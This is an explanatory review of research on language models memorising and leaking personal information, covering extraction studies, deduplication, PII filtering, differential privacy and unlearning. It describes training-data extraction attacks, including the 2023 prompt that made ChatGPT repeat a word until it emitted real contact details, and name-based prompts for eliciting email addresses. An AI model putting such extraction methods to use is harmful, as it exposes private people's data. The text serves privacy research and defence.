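Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured exact recall of contact details in the Pythia models. They searched the Pile with pattern-matching rules and checked a sample of the matches by hand, because such rules make many mistakes. Only about 30% of the strings the rules flagged as phone numbers were phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, the largest integer allowed in many computer programs, looks like a phone number because 214 is a Dallas area code. The checks left 483 genuine items: 214 email addresses, 142 phone numbers and 127 IP addresses, which identify devices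 on the internet.

For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text before it and used greedy decoding. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the one with 160 million reproduced 2.7%. The rates differed greatly by type (the phone column combines numbers with and without a country code):

| Pythia model | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers |
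|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 4.2% |

Recall of email and IP addresses rose with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Recall of phone numbers showed no clear trend, but the counts are very small. The largest model reproduced six of the 142 phone numbers, so its true rate could be from about 2% to 9%.

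The overall figure of 13.6% also depends on the mix of types of personal information in the sample, so it is not an estimate for the whole Pile. Phone numbers make up 29% of the sample but less than 2% of the roughly 17 million items that Subramani and colleagues estimate the Pile contains.

They also gave partial credit, with a score based on how many single-character changes would turn the model's output into the right answer:

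score = 1 − (number of changes / length of the right answer)

If the right answer is mary@uni.edu and the model produces john@uni.edu, four of the twelve characters are wrong and the score is 0.67, although the model has revealed only where Mary has an account. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the largest model's average score was 0.34. Subramani and colleagues take this as a sign that short prompts can extract memorised details, but that average could come largely from common endings and familiar domains.

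For phone numbers without a country code, the largest model got the area code right in 20% of cases but the remaining digits in only 3%. It may have inferred most of those correct area codes from a town named on the page. For email addresses, it got the part before the @ sign right in 26% of cases and the domain in 31%.

The study did not run a matching test on pages that Pythia had not trained on, so it cannot distinguish memorised addresses from guessed ones. But greedy decoding may also have missed memorised items that repeated sampling would find.

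### How much the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much apparent recall depends on clues in the prompt. They used three multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of web pages. They took nearly 49,000 passages in 32 languages from that collection. Each passage linked one person's name to an email address and a phone number.

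They measured the clues by looking for the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with the right answer:

overlap = length of the longest shared run / length of the right answer

For an email address, they calculate this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, ignoring endings such as ".com", and average the two, weighted by length. If the prompt contains both "Anna Berg" and "Northlake", the overlap for her address is 1. If it contains only her name, the overlap is 0.53, because the prompt includes all eight letters of "annaberg" but shares no run longer than one letter with "northlake".

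Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it did not. For phone numbers, it was 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. They read the successful cases and found that many of the phone numbers came just after a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits. Half of the 118 phone numbers were French, and the French pages contained many such near-duplicates.

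However, high overlap does not rule out memorisation. A model can memorise a page on which Anna Berg's name comes just before her address, and an overlap limit of 0.5 would exclude that page from the count. A comparison with 16,826 passages whose email addresses were not in the training data provides stronger evidence. At each level of overlap, the models completed these addresses correctly about as often as those in passages they had trained on. So for these models, copying and guessing explain most of the correct addresses. A comparison of this size could still miss a difference of up to about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 90 of the 527 addresses.

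The probability of the right answer also rose with overlap, by about as much for unseen passages as for training passages. Low perplexity on an email address is therefore poor evidence of memorisation if the prompt contains the person's name.

A few answers don't fit the explanation. Luo and colleagues write that models revealed phone numbers only when overlap was high, but their detailed results for the largest model include an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. There is also a Belarusian email address with no overlap. These very few cases are the study's best candidates for real memorisation.

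The gap between the two studies' rates for email addresses, 19.6% and 1.08%, seems to depend a great deal on which addresses they tested. A sample from the whole Pile probably includes addresses from software documentation and mailing lists that occur many times, or that already appear in the 80 tokens before the occurrence being tested. Language does not explain the gap, since the multilingual model reproduced only 21 of 2,000 addresses from English pages. Training data does not explain all of it either. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, which is nearly as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and was also trained on the Pile, and it reproduced 0.95% of the email addresses they took from the Enron collection.

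Subramani and colleagues provide good evidence that a fairly small model can complete many of the email addresses in its training data when given the text before them, but they do not show how many of those addresses it had memorised. The cue-controlled study shows that guessing can explain most of such a result, but not that it always does. In the GPT-J test, the average overlap was 0.77 for the addresses the model reproduced and 0.55 for the rest. This gap is much smaller than in the multilingual models, so clues in the prompt may explain less there. GPT-2 reproduced a private person's phone number with no prompt, which would be very hard to explain as a guess.

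### Starting from a name

Names were much less effective prompts than the original text. Luo and colleagues put each name into three short prompts in the language of the page, such as "I am Anna Berg. My email is". The largest model gave the right email address 81 times in about 146,000 attempts, or 0.06%. None of the three models gave the right phone number. When the prompt also included the person's email address, the largest model got 12 phone numbers right, all of them Russian, but in every case the email address contained the phone number's digits.

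Most of the correct email addresses were easy to guess. About four in five were Gmail addresses, usually with a version of the person's name before the @ sign. Only three of the addresses the largest model produced from these short prompts were also among the 527 it had completed from the original text. If the model had stored a link between these people and their addresses, we would expect more overlap between the two tests. Similarly, the Hubble models were much worse at filling in missing details from their planted biographies when given only a name.

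The researchers also removed the names and asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers. From about 328 million generated tokens, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of the candidates of each type. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible, which is reasonable for an attacker who wants one particular person's number, but 2,074 real numbers is not a trivial amount. To find out how many the model had memorised, one would need to know how many random numbers in the same formats would also be real.

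Facts other than contact details may be easier to extract from a model using a person's name. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as any link between a person and a fact that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover. This covers a person's job or religion even if the model cannot recite any sentence about it. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool based on this idea that checks 50 kinds of fact, from eye colour to criminal convictions.

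The first test covered eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, and used the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented people. The models' answers were usually more consistent for the famous names, but consistent answers were not always accurate. Several models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" as a person's handedness and "+1" as a phone number.

Only GPT-4o was then used with ordinary people, 303 residents of the European Union who each checked three facts about themselves. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, report how often its top answer was right. These are some of the results:

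| Fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 |
| Place of residence | 7 of 24 |
| Date of birth | 2 of 45 |
| Medical condition | 0 of 9 |
| Phone number | 0 of 4 |

GPT-4o did best on facts with only a few possible values. A first name often indicates a person's sex, and "heterosexual" is right for most people. Participants who thought that others could infer their national or cultural background from their name reported more correct answers (50.3%, compared with 28.4% for the rest), which suggests that the model was often inferring from the name. By contrast, a blind guess at a date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right. The large models were very accurate on famous people's dates of birth, so they had almost certainly learned them from their training data.

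Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o did more than give the most common answer, because it also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the tool gives the model hints. The participant enters the right answer for each fact, and the tool asks the model to complete some sentences that end in the answer's first two letters and others that end in random pairs of letters. The random pairs always contain a vowel, so a participant with blue eyes gets sentences ending in "bl" but none ending in "br", which would suggest brown. The scoring adjusts for what the model would answer about an unnamed person, which should remove some of this advantage. Giving the model the same hints with somebody else's name would show how much the participant's name contributes.

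The audit provides the least evidence about the facts people worry about most. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers caused the most concern, followed by home addresses and medical conditions, but only four people in the main study tested their phone number. Even if GPT-4o could produce half of all phone numbers, it would fail on all four about one time in sixteen.

A correct answer about an ordinary person can come from a memorised record, a clue in the name or a lucky guess, and Staufer and colleagues stress that the output alone cannot show which. A wrong answer can also harm the person it is about. Because people share names, a model may give one Anna Berg's details to someone asking about another. Adding a town to the prompt helps identify the right person, but it also gives the model another clue to guess from.

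### What has changed since the ChatGPT attack

In the best-known disclosure of personal information by a commercial chatbot, in 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes produced passages from its training data instead, some of which contained real people's names and contact details. The attackers did not need to know a name or the original text, but they could not choose whose details came out.

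The phone numbers that ChatGPT revealed in 2023 were strong evidence of memorisation, because a prompt that only repeats one word contains no clues to them. They also showed that chatbot training can hide memorised text without removing it. OpenAI has since blocked such requests and replaced the model, so the 2023 results don't show what ChatGPT would reveal today. But other prompts may still work, and in 2025 Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages of books from later commercial models.

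Chatbots can now search the web while they answer, so a correct phone number may come from a page the model has just retrieved. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies a related risk, that language models can piece together scattered public information about a person. This may be a greater danger to that person than memorisation. Staufer and colleagues point out that the same question can get different answers as the search results change, which also makes audits harder.

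Most of the detailed measurements come from old models with public training data, because researchers need that data to check the answers. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia from 2023. Google has tested a newer model, VaultGemma, for memorised text, but trained it with differential privacy, which most developers do not use. Current commercial models are far more capable, and their developers may filter out personal information before training or teach the models to refuse requests for it. These differences could raise or lower the risk, so a rate measured on Pythia is a poor estimate for current models. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for news articles, not private addresses.

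### Confidential records

Nearly all the text in these studies was already public, which limits what they can show about medical records or private messages. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, could test confidential text because several of them work at a university hospital in Munich. They fine-tuned models on about 21,000 of its discharge letters, written in German between 1996 and 2014. The models learned to read a letter and write a plan for the patient's further treatment. The letters contained names, but the researchers had masked the names in the plans. In the bank experiment with planted codes, by contrast, every reply contained the code.

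The test was whether someone with a redacted letter could use the model to fill in the missing names. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and used greedy decoding. In a second version, they also supplied the first letter of the name. Since the original models had never trained on these letters, their results indicate how many names a model can get right from the context alone. These are the numbers of correct names, counting repeats:

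| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before, with first letter | After, with first letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 15 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 | 38 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 90 | 70 |

When the models were given the first letter, fine-tuning increased the number of correct names in the four smallest models and reduced it in the three largest. The biggest increase, from 25 to 91, is not typical. Szep and colleagues trained that model five times, and the other four versions produced 29 to 36 correct names. All five versions produced 12 to 15 different names, compared with 15 for the original model.

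The results for other types of information are no clearer. Before fine-tuning, the smallest Llama model correctly completed 0.93% of all the personal details in the letters, including dates, postcodes and addresses. After fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.60%, mainly because the model produced far fewer correct postcodes. On a set of artificial financial documents, the rate rose from 10.0% to 11.3%, so the fine-tuned model could also have guessed most of its correct answers there.

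A looser count, which accepts any name that occurs anywhere in the letters, gives much larger numbers but is a poor measure of memorisation. When the prompt described the task as recovering lost data, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced 46,186 matches. With the same prompt, the original model, which had never been trained on the letters, produced 45,637. Nearly all the matches must therefore have come from common names or from copying the prompt.

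Szep and colleagues conclude that models memorise personal information that appears only in their inputs. Their best evidence is that the fine-tuned model gave the names in its training letters much higher probability than the original model did. But fine-tuning on German discharge letters should also make the names in other German discharge letters more predictable. The roughly 2,600 letters that the researchers set aside for testing would make good controls. If the names in the training letters gained more probability than the names in the test letters, the difference would be memorisation.

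The study points to a modest risk of memorisation in small models, and to much less extraction than its largest counts suggest. It does not show that hospitals can fine-tune models safely, because the tests mostly used a version of LoRA, and EZ-MIA detected far more training documents when fine-tuning had updated every parameter. The hospital kept its records and the fine-tuned models within its own systems, which protects patients but prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

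## Can memorisation be prevented before or during training?

A hospital can keep a fine-tuned model on its own computers, but a company that releases a model to the public has to limit what the model memorises. The company can remove repeated text or personal information from the training data, or change the training procedure so that no single passage has much influence.

### Deleting repeated text

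Web data contains a lot of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages whose creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

They wrote two programs to clean up such data. One looks for runs of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document and deletes the extra copies. To find them quickly, it sorts every position in the dataset alphabetically by the text that follows, which puts identical passages next to each other. The other program compares whole documents by estimating how many five-token sequences they share:

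overlap = sequences in both documents / sequences in either document

If the overlap is high, a slower comparison checks whether the documents are at least 80% alike. This catches pages from one website template that differ only in place names and dates.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 dataset and on two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens a model produced belonged to copied passages at least 50 tokens long. The figure was 0.14% after removing exact repeats and 0.19% after removing near-duplicate documents. Deduplication did not worsen perplexity on unseen text, and it improved perplexity on Wikipedia.

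Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, showed why deduplication has such a large effect. Passages with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as passages with one copy, so removing nine of the ten copies reduces the risk by much more than a factor of ten. They also counted the distinct training passages in a million samples from two of Lee and colleagues' models, and the model trained on deduplicated data produced about 20 times fewer than the other.

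Deduplication still leaves one copy of everything, so Lee and colleagues say it is not enough for bank passwords or medical records, which they think should never be in training data. It also misses repeated passages shorter than 50 tokens. If ten web pages give somebody's phone number in ten differently worded sentences, the program leaves all ten.

### Near-duplicates and mosaic memory

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-duplicate adds to memorisation compared with an exact copy. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and randomly chose about half. They inserted each chosen passage and nine altered versions of it into a book, then continued training an existing model on the books. They then ran a membership test on all 200 passages and used its AUC to measure how strongly the model had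 memorised the inserted ones.

To convert the AUC into a number of copies, they repeated the training with one exact copy of each planted passage, then two, and so on up to ten. In one run, the versions with 10 of their 100 tokens replaced gave the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies would have. One of those was the original, so the nine altered versions did the work of 5.36 copies:

equivalent per near-duplicate = (6.36 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.60

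Across four models, the average at this level of alteration ranged from 0.60 to 0.65. It was still 0.13 to 0.19 when half the tokens were replaced. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens reduced the value less, to 0.83. Across all types of alteration, near-duplicates with about 10% of their text changed had 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments.

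Near-duplicates also made the passages easier to extract. The researchers gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each planted passage and scored the similarity of its continuation to the real one from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.34 after training on ten exact copies, 0.20 after one exact copy and nine versions with 10% of the tokens replaced, and 0.11 after one copy alone.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original wording counted for more. The models in the study had fewer than 3 billion parameters, so this may not hold for larger ones. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact copies as models become more capable.

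To see how common near-duplicates are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose creators had removed about half of the original data by deleting near-identical documents. The researchers chose 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each. On average, each also had about 3,000 near-duplicates within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. They scanned 5% of the dataset and scaled up the counts. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), Imperial College's news article about the study, reports the 20,000 without the number of edits, so readers may assume that each near-duplicate has 60% to 80% of the effect of an exact copy. That range applies to the 3,000 within 10 edits, while a near-duplicate with around 50 edits has only 20% to 40% of the effect.

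Deleting every repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each passage. A shorter minimum length, such as 20 tokens, would catch more of them but also cut useful text out of the middle of documents.

These counts describe unusually repetitive text. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that all follow the same template, and Shilov and colleagues do not expect a randomly chosen passage to have many near-duplicates. The equivalence also applies to a passage as a whole, so thousands of staff directory entries that differ only in name and number mostly teach the model the layout, not any one person's number. The greater privacy risk comes from text that changes while the secret stays the same. Ntumba gives the example of someone who updates their tax documents with an AI assistant every month. If the company trains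 on those conversations, the training data may contain the same tax number in many slightly different versions of the documents.

### Deleting personal information

Filtering can protect a phone number even if it occurs only once, as long as the filter finds it. The main obstacle for pre-training data is speed. Subramani and colleagues consider model-based detectors far too slow for such large datasets, so developers who filter at all tend to use pattern-matching rules. Most of the strings that Subramani and colleagues' own rules flag as phone numbers are something else, so deleting every match in the Pile would also delete about a million other strings. Missed phone numbers matter more for privacy than these false matches, but the study did not measure how many real numbers the rules missed. The rules also cover only American and Canadian formats.

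Developers can use slower tools to detect sensitive information in smaller datasets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on the text of 1,773 annotated documents. For US social security numbers, recall (the share that a detector finds) ranged from 70% for Microsoft's Azure service to 97% for Presidio, another Microsoft tool. But seven of the eleven types of sensitive information in the documents were not supported by any of the four detectors.

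Presidio did much worse in a broader test. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, designed to cover many formats and levels of difficulty. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, which include religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, and only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. The best detector, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 77% of the most sensitive items and 84% of partial mentions. A rule can match the fixed format of a social security number, but people can mention their religion in many different ways. Language models handle this variety better, but running one over trillions of tokens would be very expensive, and even the best one missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive items.

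Filtering can also affect the personal information that stays in the data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that adding personal information to the training data could increase memorisation of other personal information by up to about 7.5 times. Thorough filtering may therefore protect some of the information it misses. But they found that after they removed some people's information, models memorised other people's instead. A developer who deletes the records a model is known to reveal should test whether the new model reveals others.

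### Identifying people without their names

Even a perfect detector of names and numbers would miss some text that identifies people. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a name or home address, from quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. For example, thousands of people are vets and thousands have recently adopted twins, but a village probably has only one vet who adopted twins last spring.

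Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this by simulating an attacker who knows three facts about a person. They took patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and ran them through Azure's tool for removing personal information. They then split each original description into single claims, picked three at random, paraphrased them and searched the cleaned data for the record that matched best. A language model judged that the attacker could learn 74% of the original description from that record.

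This doesn't mean that the attacker could identify 74% of patients. Much of what remained was probably symptoms and medical history, which the tool is not meant to remove, and the records would be useless without them. The patients come from exam questions, and the attacker could search the whole dataset, whereas someone with only a model trained on it would first have to extract the record. Still, the test shows that removing names does not make a memorised medical record harmless. Finding the person behind a record is also getting easier. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which language models link anonymised records to specific people.

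Xin and colleagues also tried replacing the records with artificial ones, written by a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the originals. An attacker could still learn 48% of the information. Fine-tuning with differential privacy gave the strongest protection, but the artificial patient descriptions were then less helpful for answering the exam questions than no description.

### One step of differentially private training

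Differential privacy does not require anyone to recognise a secret. It limits how much the model can learn from any one training example, whatever the example contains. In the small networks of *The Secret Sharer*, it removed nearly all sign of the planted numbers. Each training step works like this:

1. Choose a batch at random, so that every example has the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
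3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of C times a number called the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as usual.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1, an ordinary passage has a gradient of length 0.7, and a passage with an unfamiliar phone number has one of length 8. Clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged and divides the second by 8, which removes most of the surprising passage's extra influence. A phone number that occurs in only one passage can then add at most 1 to the batch's total gradient, and the noise obscures that contribution. The noise hardly matters for a rule of grammar that 10,000 passages in the batch follow, because their gradients can add up to thousands in a shared direction.

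Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Noise of 0.61 would not hide a contribution of 1 from someone who knew which batch included it, so much of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so any one sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch, and nobody who examines the finished model knows which batches included it.

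### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee compares two training runs that differ in one sequence. For any outcome, such as the finished model producing a particular phone number,

Pr(outcome with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome without it) + δ

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, including one sequence in the training data can raise the probability of an outcome to at most about 7.4 times what it would be without that sequence, plus δ.

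If a random ten-digit phone number occurs in only one sequence, a model trained without that sequence can only guess the number, with a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing it in one attempt. Training on the sequence raises that chance to at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1.2 billion. At one token per digit, that maximum corresponds to a perplexity of about 8, not far below the 10 of a blind guess.

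Repetition quickly weakens this guarantee. If the number occurs in k sequences, removing all of them takes k steps, and each step can multiply the probability by 7.4. The allowance δ grows too. With VaultGemma's values, the limits are:

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance of producing it in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 160 million |
| 5 | 1 in 390,000 |
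| 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 or more | no limit |

These are worst cases, and the real chances may be much lower. But if a number appears in a dozen sequences, ε and δ alone no longer guarantee any protection.

What counts as one example therefore matters a great deal. VaultGemma protects a single sequence, not a whole document or a person. Google's software split long documents into several sequences, and its sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. A phone number in the footer of every page of a long report could easily appear in more sequences than the guarantee covers. Protecting a whole document would mean clipping the combined gradient of all its sequences. Protecting a person would mean finding all the text about them and clipping its combined gradient. Finding that text is hard on the open web, where people often write about each other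 without giving full names.

### What VaultGemma lost and what it still memorised

Clipping and noise make a model less capable. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. These are three of the scores, in percent:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
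| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers describe it as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain all of its gap with Gemma 3, which is a newer design, whereas VaultGemma used Gemma 2's training data.

The biggest difference was on trivia, as one would expect, because the method limits learning from text that appears in only a few sequences, whether it contains a fact or a secret. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy in longer answers. On topics in artificial intelligence, VaultGemma had an average factual accuracy score of 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B and 28% for GPT-2.

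Sinha and colleagues at Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma. They tested about a million samples from the training data, prompting with a 50-token prefix and checking whether the model produced the 50-token suffix that followed. VaultGemma reproduced none of the suffixes, even allowing for differences of up to 10%, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. If VaultGemma's true rate were above about 3 in a million, a test of this size would probably have found at least one case.

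A test of repeated text gave a very different result. In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile and whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. These are the shares of passages whose next 50 tokens each model reproduced exactly in one attempt:

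| Model | Reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how often these passages occurred in it. They also didn't test unseen passages for comparison, so some of the 7.6% may be text that any good model could predict. But it is hard to explain one of their examples that way, because VaultGemma was given the first half of a cryptographic hash and correctly produced the other 20 characters, which have no pattern to guess from. The hash was probably in many training sequences, since the guarantee makes it extremely unlikely that the model learned it from one or two.

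Diwan and colleagues see no conflict with the guarantee, and argue that most of Google's random samples occurred only once. That may not be the whole explanation, because a random sample of web text should include some repeated passages. If one sample in a thousand had been as easy to extract as the Pile passages, Google would have tested about 1,000 of them and found around 76 matches. Either such passages were much rarer in Google's data or the tests differed in some other way, and outsiders cannot check which.

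Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts such as "Email address of {name} is", filled in with common first names. Two of the answers contained details of real people. They acknowledge that this is not good evidence of memorisation, since the model may have guessed the details.

### Secrets that are already in the model

None of these measures helps with a model that has already finished training, and most existing models were trained without differential privacy. Developers sometimes add it only when they fine-tune. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning protects the new data but does not erase what the model memorised earlier. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* points out that overlap between the fine-tuning data and the pre-training data can undermine even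 the protection for the new data.

Some secrets will also get past every filter, and a developer may discover one only when somebody extracts it. Other information becomes a problem later. The maintainer of a software project may willingly publish a phone number for years, then take it down after receiving threats. Borkar and colleagues note that people may have the right to ask for their information to be removed from training. Deleting the number from the dataset protects the maintainer in future models, but the current one can still produce it, and retraining from scratch is usually too expensive for a single request.

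## Can a trained model be made to forget?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Engineers cannot simply find a phone number in the model and delete it, because the parameters that help produce the number also help produce other text.

### Erasure rights and the anonymity question

People want models to forget partly because some models have disclosed private details. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the Korean chatbot Iruda, which produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers and became the subject of a privacy lawsuit in 2021. Another reason is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, with some exceptions. California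 gives businesses 45 days to answer such a request, or 90 with an extension, which is usually enough time to delete a database record. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data, but describes that reading as open to debate.

The answer depends partly on whether a model counts as anonymous, because the GDPR applies only to personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion on this on 17 December 2024. EDPB (2024) holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should judge each case separately. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant":

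- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that queries would bring out such data, whether or not the user intended it

An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The developer must support a claim of anonymity with evidence, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

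Some of the measurements that developers often quote would not be enough to show that the chance of extraction is "insignificant". OpenAI's count of copied news passages in ordinary conversations is weak evidence about deliberate extraction, and testing one greedy completion per passage misses text that only repeated sampling would find. "Insignificant" also has no numerical threshold, so a regulator still has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance per attempt is small enough when an attacker can make a million attempts.

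*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues instead that a model's parameters encode probabilities rather than retrievable records, and that verbatim memorisation is rare and mostly affects repeated text. It concludes that the privacy risk arises when a model outputs something. US privacy law generally imposes liability for disclosing or misusing information, so on this view the parameters alone do not violate anyone's privacy.

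Much of the brief is right, since a large model has room for only a small fraction of its training data. But it understates the risk to personal information. It treats the 0.1% from the GPT-2 study as a measured rate, when it is only a loose lower bound. It also classes phone numbers as predictable text with few plausible continuations, but a model that gives ten unguessable digits a high probability has stored them in the sense that matters to the number's owner.

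Bogen and colleagues agree that a model is not a database, but they draw a different lesson, which is that the company has no record to delete.

### A model retrained without the text

Researchers usually judge unlearning against a model trained from scratch on the same data without the text in question, because text that was never in the training data cannot have affected the parameters. They often call this the "gold standard", and developers rarely meet it.

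The most obvious obstacle to retraining is its cost. Thousands of people may ask for deletion, and even if a developer handles their requests in batches, each batch means training the whole model again. Cheaper procedures give the same guarantee, but only if the developer organised the original training with later deletion in mind, so nobody can apply them afterwards to a model such as Llama 3.

The developer also has to find the text. One person's phone number may be in a directory, in someone else's email and in several near-duplicates of both. Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a company to delete their photographs. The company has to decide whether the request covers family pictures, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Leaving these pictures out of the deletion keeps some of the person's information, but including them deletes other people's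 data.

Even a model perfectly retrained without the deleted text may output what the person wanted removed. It can guess an employee's email address from the pattern of the company's other addresses. It can also infer someone's likely illness if a user supplies a few facts about them and the training data describes similar people. Retraining only ensures that the deleted text no longer makes such an output more likely. The standard is therefore to reduce that text's predictability to an ordinary level, rather than its probability to zero.

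### Training in reverse

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues introduced for specific passages in language models. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a passage x. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of loss(x)

Each step makes the passage less probable and so raises its perplexity.

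In ordinary training, the push on the correct token fades as the model learns, so with the sign reversed it starts weak and grows. In the toy model with 1,000 tokens and a step size of 1, a memorised token with a probability of 0.98 takes a little over 40 reversed steps to fall to 0.90, but only about 20 more to return to 0.001. After that, every step divides the probability by almost 2.7, and it never settles because the loss has no upper limit. In a real model, the growing updates also disturb parameters the model uses for other text.

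Many later methods therefore add a term for text that the model should still predict well. They minimise

λ × (loss on text to keep) − (loss on text to forget)

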